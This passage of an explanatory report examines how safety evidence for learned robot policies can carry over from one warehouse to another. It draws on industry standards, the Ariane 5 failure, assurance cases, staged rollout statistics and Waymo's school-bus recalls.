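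European space projects use *qualification by similarity* under the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Unmodified equipment needs no new qualification tests if it has passed tests at least as severe as those the new mission requires. If the earlier tests were milder, engineers cover the difference with further tests, called *delta qualification*.

| Route | Environment | Configuration | Failure reporting |
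|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, statistical testing | Tests match the distribution of real demands | One version, retested from scratch after a correction | Every failure detected, and none found |
| IEC 61508, proven in use | Same or sufficiently close; differences analyzed and tested | Same element, with a clearly limited function | Only periods with effective detection and reporting count |
| DO-178C, service history | Past use relevant; extra verification if the environment differs | Software under control; effects of changes analyzed | Problems reported, recorded and retrievable |
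| EN 50129, cross-acceptance | Differences listed and their risks controlled | Approved product plus stated adaptations | Known hazards recorded in the original safety case |
| ECSS, similarity | Earlier tests at least as severe | Same design, maker and manufacturing process | Earlier test results and defects reviewed |

Only statistical testing insists that the environment match in full. The other routes allow differences, provided that somebody finds them and deals with them.

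ECSS comes closest to a workable definition of similarity, but its definition depends on a scale of severity. If a valve survives strong vibration, engineers can reasonably expect it to survive weaker vibration of the same kind. For a learned policy, many site attributes have no such order. Bright light may be harder than dim light for one policy and easier for another. The rule is more useful for attributes with a known physical effect, such as floor friction. If the robot stopped in time on wet concrete at site A, it should stop at least as soon on a floor with better grip at site B, all else being equal.

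### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to software that had worked on Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and motion. One part of the software aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need this, but the engineers kept the function.

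In flight, the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket tore apart.

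Ariane 4's record met two of the three conditions in the table quite well. The software was nearly unchanged, and a loss of guidance would have been hard to miss. But the environment was different, and more Ariane 4 flights would not have helped, because none would have produced the velocities that caused Ariane 5's failure. In the terms used for warehouses, Ariane 5 placed a class of demand on the software that Ariane 4 never had.

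The engineers had found seven conversions that might overflow but protected only four, partly to limit the load on the processor. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no sign that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the parties had agreed to leave out of the system's requirements.

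After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the software with data from the actual flight. One simulation with the right trajectory could therefore have revealed the problem before launch. The engineers needed a test aimed at the difference between the rockets much more than a longer record.

### The case for strict rules

Ariane 5 is a strong argument for strictness because the relevant difference should have been easier to find there than it is for a learned policy. A reviewer could have compared the expected velocity with the limit of a 16-bit integer. The engineers at B have no such number to check for a policy that tolerates new wallpaper but fails when its camera moves. If they have to prove only that they dealt with every *known* difference, they may well miss the one that matters.

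Strict rules also put the burden of uncertainty on the people who can reduce it. A maker that wants to sell robots to B has an incentive to call the sites similar, but the workers at B are the ones who get hurt if it is wrong. For task failures, strict rules add little work because repeating the tests takes only hours.

A third argument is that strict rules encourage better designs. If nobody can show that a learned policy is safe at B, the integrator has to rely on a separate safety system, such as a scanner that cuts the power. Engineers can freeze its software and list most of the inputs that matter, including speed, load, stopping time and lines of sight, so the old rules suit it much better than they suit the policy.

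### The case for adapting them

No two warehouses place exactly the same demands on a robot, so a company may never meet the strict conditions. If any difference disqualifies the record from site A, every site has to collect its own evidence from scratch, which is impractical for rare hazards.

Frequent updates make this worse. Suppose a hundred robots run day and night and the maker updates their policy every month. Each version gathers about 73,000 hours, and a record with no failures supports a bound of about 41 failures per million hours. To reach one per million, the maker would have to leave the policy unchanged for 41 months. A rule that restarts the record after each update could make robots more dangerous, since a maker would have to give up its record to fix a fault.

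Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest a possible way around this for self-driving vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). If a simpler safety system without machine learning catches most of the learned system's errors, the vehicle's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant as the learned system changes. They call this only a first approximation, because an update can change which errors the safety system has to catch.

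The caveat can matter a great deal. Suppose the policy makes one dangerous movement per thousand hours and the scanner fails to prevent harm from one in a thousand of those movements. The result is one hazardous failure per million hours. After an update, the policy makes dangerous movements just as often, but more of them happen where the scanner has a poor view, so it fails to prevent harm from one in a hundred. The hazardous failure rate is now ten times higher, although the scanner hasn't changed. Moving the robot from site A to site B could have the same effect without any update.

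### Which conditions to keep

The environment condition seems the best one to relax, since it is the only one that no company can fully meet. The railway method is a good model because it lets the engineers use A's record but requires them to look for differences and test those that might matter. However, it only covers differences the engineers find, so for a learned policy they should also run a supervised trial at B, which can reveal others.

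There is less reason to relax the other two conditions. A maker can easily record which version of the policy produced each hour of evidence, and can rerun old tests after every update. It should not combine hours from different versions without an argument that the update did not make the policy worse. Failure reporting probably has to be stricter than in the older industries, because a robot's near misses are easy to overlook. If A had no sensors to detect near misses, its record of hazardous failures should count for very little at B, even if the two warehouses are identical.

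The hardest case is a learned system that is the safety function. A hypothetical example in Social Europe is a forklift whose AI should recognize people and brake, but fails to recognize a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. A simpler scanner may not solve this, because it could stop the forklift for every box and make it useless. Detection depends on clothing, posture, shadows, whatever partly hides the person, and other factors that nobody can list in full. The strict rules seem right here despite their drawbacks. Until the maker can show that the system detects people in B's aisles, with B's boxes and lighting, the forklift should run slowly enough for its driver to stop it, or stay out of areas where people walk.

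## How is the argument for a new site built and challenged?

Standards mostly don't specify how the engineers should combine a site survey, a corrected failure rate and a supervised trial into one decision about B. In many safety-critical industries, engineers combine such evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place.

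An assurance case starts with a *claim*, such as "the robot drops at most one load in 200 picks". The *context* is the set of conditions the claim covers, including the software version, the goods and the building. The *argument* is the reasoning for why the *evidence*, such as test logs and measurements, supports the claim. A good case also records *doubts*, which are reasons a step might fail, and any responses to them. If the context changes from A to B, the engineers need a new reason to think the logs from A are relevant.

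UL 4600 is a safety-case standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the case covers the vehicle and all other support that contributes to safety. For a warehouse robot, that would include the people who clean its lenses and answer its calls for help. According to UL, the standard sets no fixed number of test miles, but the case must include a credible argument that the sensors detect the relevant objects within the intended operational design domain. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* explains that ISO 5083 also ties the safety case to specific features and environments. SACE, a method from the University of York, begins with the operating context and has a separate stage for what happens when the system leaves it. York's companion method for learned components, AMLAS, includes checks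 on whether the training data are complete and relevant to that context.

### An argument for warehouse B

Suppose the engineers want A's record to support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the robot drops at most one load in 200 picks at B. The record contains 3,000 picks without a drop. Their case has six subclaims, all of which must hold.

| Subclaim | Evidence the engineers offer |
|---|---|
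| B's robot has the same hardware and software | Parts list, software version, calibration report |
| Both sites detect and report drops alike | Same load sensor and log format |
| B's attributes lie within ranges that tests have covered | Site survey, plus bench tests at up to 1,000 lux, because A's shelves get 300 lux and B's get 900 |
| B has no new demand class | Last year's orders at B, sorted into A's package types |
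| The bound allows for B's mix of demands | A recalculation that raises it from 0.001 to 0.005 |
| A local trial agrees with the prediction | 200 picks at B without a drop |

An assessor can challenge each row. The software versions may match while the robots differ, for example in how far each wrist camera is from its correct position. The assessor could ask the engineers to have B's robot repeat a fixed set of A's picks, with the same packages in the same places. The maker also has to freeze the policy, because Yang and colleagues treat a system as new, and in need of assessment, when any safety-relevant component changes.

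The record at A may lack drops only because nobody counted them. Suppose staff stopped the robot during 12 of the 3,000 picks because a package was slipping, so nobody knows how those picks would have ended. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the range of failure rates from counting none of the interrupted attempts as failures to counting all of them, which here is 0 to 0.4%. If all 12 count as drops, the 95% upper bound at A is about 0.65%, already above the limit claimed for B. The engineers could review video of the 12 picks and then test the detector. If they deliberately make the robot drop 60 packages at each site and the log records every drop, they can be 95% confident that the detector catches at least 95% of such drops.

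A less obvious gap in the survey is that no test combined a transparent package with bright light. The bench tests in bright light used cardboard boxes, and the robot picked all of A's transparent packages in dimmer light, so each attribute is within its tested range but the combination is untested. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) makes the related point that a safety case for a self-driving vehicle needs to show how well the test scenarios cover the operational design domain, as well as which tests the vehicle passed. The engineers can stage the combinations that seem likely to matter. To find attributes that nobody has listed, the assessor should walk through B with the people who work there.

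B's order records list products but don't show that staff wrap some of them in shiny film before dispatch, so the assessor can check random packages on the packing line. If 300 packages all belong to classes that A handled, up to 1% of B's packages could still be of a new kind. If the robot dropped all of those, they alone would put B's failure rate at twice the limit. Lowering that 1% to 0.1% takes about 3,000 packages, so the claim that B has no new class also needs a fair amount of data.

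The correction for mix doesn't account for the glare from site B's skylight because site A's record includes no such glare, so only tests in glare can answer that objection.

Finally, the local trial is too short. A robot that drops one load in 100, twice the limit, would still have a 13% chance of making 200 clean picks. The engineers may also have run the trial on a quiet morning. They could answer with 600 clean picks spread over several shifts, but those picks would support the limit without evidence from A. A longer trial is therefore the best answer to most of these objections for dropped loads, but for rare hazards the engineers have to rely much more on the other five subclaims.

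An assessor may find every subclaim convincing and still have substantial doubt about the whole argument. If the assessor is 95% sure of each one and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all six hold is only about 74%. It helps to write down the worst effect each remaining doubt could have. The entry for glare, for example, might read, "We have no recorded picks in glare. If the robot drops every transparent package in glare, it fails on 5% of all picks at B."

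### Four possible verdicts

The assessor can accept site A's record if the engineers have answered the objections. This still depends on site B staying as the survey found it, and B's owner may replace the lamps without telling anyone. For each site condition that a safety claim depends on, Yang and colleagues recommend recording its acceptable range, who is responsible for it, how and how often someone checks it, and who must give notice of a planned change.

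The assessor can also *accept with limits*. At B, the company could keep transparent packages out of the sunlit aisle until the robot has passed tests in glare. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a similar measure for cars, in which the maker temporarily turns off automated driving on certain sections of road to keep the remaining risk acceptable.

A third option is to *discount* the evidence. Insurers have a standard method for this, called credibility weighting:

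estimate for B = Z × B's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate elsewhere, with Z = n / (n + K).

Here n is the number of picks at B, and K is the number of local picks that would carry as much weight as the outside record. For company 2's ten warehouses in the earlier example, K is about 530. If an eleventh warehouse has 8 drops in its first 530 picks, or 1.5%, and the others average 1%, the estimate is 1.25%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies credibility weights to insurance for self-driving vehicles whose operating conditions change.

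Discounting makes sense when the assessor knows that sites vary but has no specific objection to this one. It does not solve a specific problem such as glare, because A's picks provide no evidence about conditions that A never had, even when counted at half their value.

The last option is to *start afresh*. This seems right if the maker has changed the policy and can't show that the new version is no worse, or if A had no reliable way to detect failures.

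### Introducing the robot in stages

The company can put one robot to work at B and expand only while nothing goes wrong, instead of judging similarity in advance. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much confidence this justifies. They estimate how likely the system is to get through a limited further period without a mishap, rather than trying to show that its failure rate is very low.

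The calculation needs a prior probability P that the system has no design fault that could ever cause a mishap. A high P is implausible for a learned policy, but more plausible for a simple safety system that stops the robot when something comes too close. If the system does have a fault, let q be its probability of a mishap per demand. After T demands without a mishap, the probability of completing another F demands without one is

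[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T+F)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T].

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that makes this probability lowest. That value is neither very large nor very small, because a very large q would probably have caused a mishap already and a very small one would probably not cause any in the next period.

Suppose P is 0.9 and the next stage is five times as long as the trial. In the worst case, a faulty system has a 69% chance of completing the trial without a mishap, but only a 16% chance of then completing the next stage without one. Since the system is probably not faulty, after two weeks without a mishap the company could be 94% confident of having none in the next ten.

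The result depends heavily on P. For 95% confidence, Bishop and colleagues find that the next stage can be five times as long as the past operation if P is 0.92, but only equally long if P is 0.82 and a fifth as long if P is 0.5. The company also uses up this operating time faster as it adds robots, because ten robots accumulate ten weeks of operation in one week. If the fleet grows at a constant rate from nothing, one clean year supports only about 1.45 more years, even when the next stage can have five times the past operating time.

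All this assumes that neither the machine nor the way people use it changes. Bishop and colleagues consider this realistic for machines with limited tasks in factories and mines, but much less so for cars that consumers drive everywhere. At B, adding robots in the same aisles on the same shift roughly fits the assumption, but moving from an empty night shift to a day shift with forty people an hour doesn't, because the robots encountered no people at night. With staged introduction, the company therefore still has to judge how similar each stage is to the one before, although this is usually easier than comparing two warehouses.

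A single mishap also removes all of the confidence. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a mishap would be a strong sign that the system is unsafe. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend this kind of calculation to records that contain failures. They list successful operation in other environments as one source of prior belief, so A's record can support the starting confidence at B. They also warn that even small departures from independence between demands can significantly affect such results.

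### How companies enter a new site

Driverless-taxi companies introduce their cars in stages. Waymo (2023) describes sending a few cars to a new city, where specialists first drive them manually and then supervise while the cars drive themselves. Meanwhile, engineers can measure how well the software generalizes by testing it in a virtual replica of the city. The supervised stage can be long. Waymo (2022) reports that it drove 2.7 million autonomous miles in San Francisco in one year, with specialists behind the wheel, while introducing a new generation of its system.

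When Waymo (2025) announced driverless operation in Miami and four other cities, it said it compares performance in each city with a "proven baseline", looks for unique local characteristics, and refines the system where necessary. This is similar to cross-acceptance in railways. But if the refinement changes the software, the record from earlier cities comes from an older version.

Waymo (2025) says that it judges readiness before deployment and then uses field data to check its predictions. Its Case Credibility Assessment addresses whether the claims, argument and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025). These are sensible steps, but an outsider would need the pass marks and the results for each city to judge whether a particular decision was justified.

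Warehouse robot suppliers commonly run a site acceptance test, in which the installed robot must reach the throughput and error rate agreed in the contract. This test can serve as the local trial in an argument about dropped loads, but the contract may not require anyone to count near misses.

When a robot works at several sites, its average success rate can hide poor performance at one of them. Yang and colleagues give the example of three sites with success rates of 88%, 86% and 72%, for a fleet average of 82%. They advise reporting each site's estimate along with its *exposure weight*, which is its share of the work behind the average. If the third site did only 5% of the work, the average would be about 86%, even though that site's success rate was still 72%.

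The problem could realistically occur with driverless taxis. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* estimates from Waymo's published milestones that its cars drove about 116 million miles in four cities over the study period. Austin, Texas, accounted for 7.3 million of those miles, or 6%. If Austin's crash rate were three times that of the other three cities, the four-city average would be only about 13% higher than the rate in those three.

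### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. In fall 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly failed to stay stopped. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to the American road safety regulator. Its software had long included features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and they drove on. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions, and by November 17 it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.

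The recall report attributes the violations to the software, not to anything unusual about Austin, and schools in Atlanta recorded violations too. An assessor who relied on a clean record from before August would have been misled because the first subclaim, that the software is the same, was false. That record would have covered a version that did not behave this way.

The failures were also easy to miss. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, bus drivers had not reported the violations, and the school district found them only when it reviewed video from cameras on its buses. A city without such cameras could have had as many violations and no record of them.

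Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars handled school buses better than human drivers after the update, and that it declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service. But violations continued, and Education Week (2026) reports that districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pickup and drop-off hours. That restriction would have been a form of acceptance with limits, and Waymo could have resumed those rides after collecting enough video without violations.

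One later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. An argument based only on the car's software would not have covered the assistant's mistake, so the argument for a new site has to include remote staff.

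In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had fixed the defect. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

Local conditions may have contributed. The Independent quotes Waymo as saying it worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". But neither the recall report nor the preliminary NTSB account attributes the incidents to anything specific to Austin. The case is much better evidence that a company can validate a fix and still see failures in service than that Austin's buses are unusually hard to recognize.

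### Setting the criteria before the results

In Austin, the decisive evidence came from a school district, which was not selling rides. At a warehouse, however, the people who want to deploy the robot usually also choose the attributes and run the trial, which can bias the result even if they are honest. For example, A and B passed the earlier attribute comparison with equal weights but failed it with the weights for policy 2. An engineer who has seen both results can easily think of a reason to prefer equal weights. If two dissimilar sites can be compared in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

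Trials have the same problem. Suppose a robot must make 600 clean picks in a row to pass, and the engineers restart the count whenever it drops something. A robot that drops one load in 100, twice the limit, will eventually pass, after an average of about 41,000 picks, or 83 hours at 500 picks an hour. The parties should therefore agree in advance on the length of the trial and what happens after a drop, as well as on the attributes, the weights, the equivalence margin and how to count interrupted picks.

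Yang and colleagues would set the limits from a risk analysis before anyone compares results, and apply them to each critical condition separately. In their example, two models each run 1,000 trials with people present. Model A completes 94% of its tasks and makes 12 unsafe movements, while model B completes 91% and makes 2. If the limit on unsafe movements is 1%, model A fails because the upper bound on its rate is about 1.9%, while model B passes with an upper bound of 0.6%. A team that chose its criteria after seeing the results could have picked model A for its higher success rate.

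The choice of what to count also affects how people behave. Zhao and colleagues warn that treating disengagements as a measure of safety gives companies a reason to reduce disengagements instead of danger. If a trial at B fails at the third human takeover, a supervisor may hesitate to make it.

Engineers may discover the shiny film on the second day of the trial, when strictly fixed criteria would prevent them from adding it to the tests. Yang and colleagues propose that only the authority that accepts the remaining risk may relax a safety-relevant alarm limit on a working robot, and that it must record the decision. Tightening a limit would be easier, though it would need an assessment if it changed how the robot operates or caused many more alarms. A similar rule would suit site comparisons, letting anyone add the shiny film to the list of things to test but preventing the company selling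 the robot from removing it.
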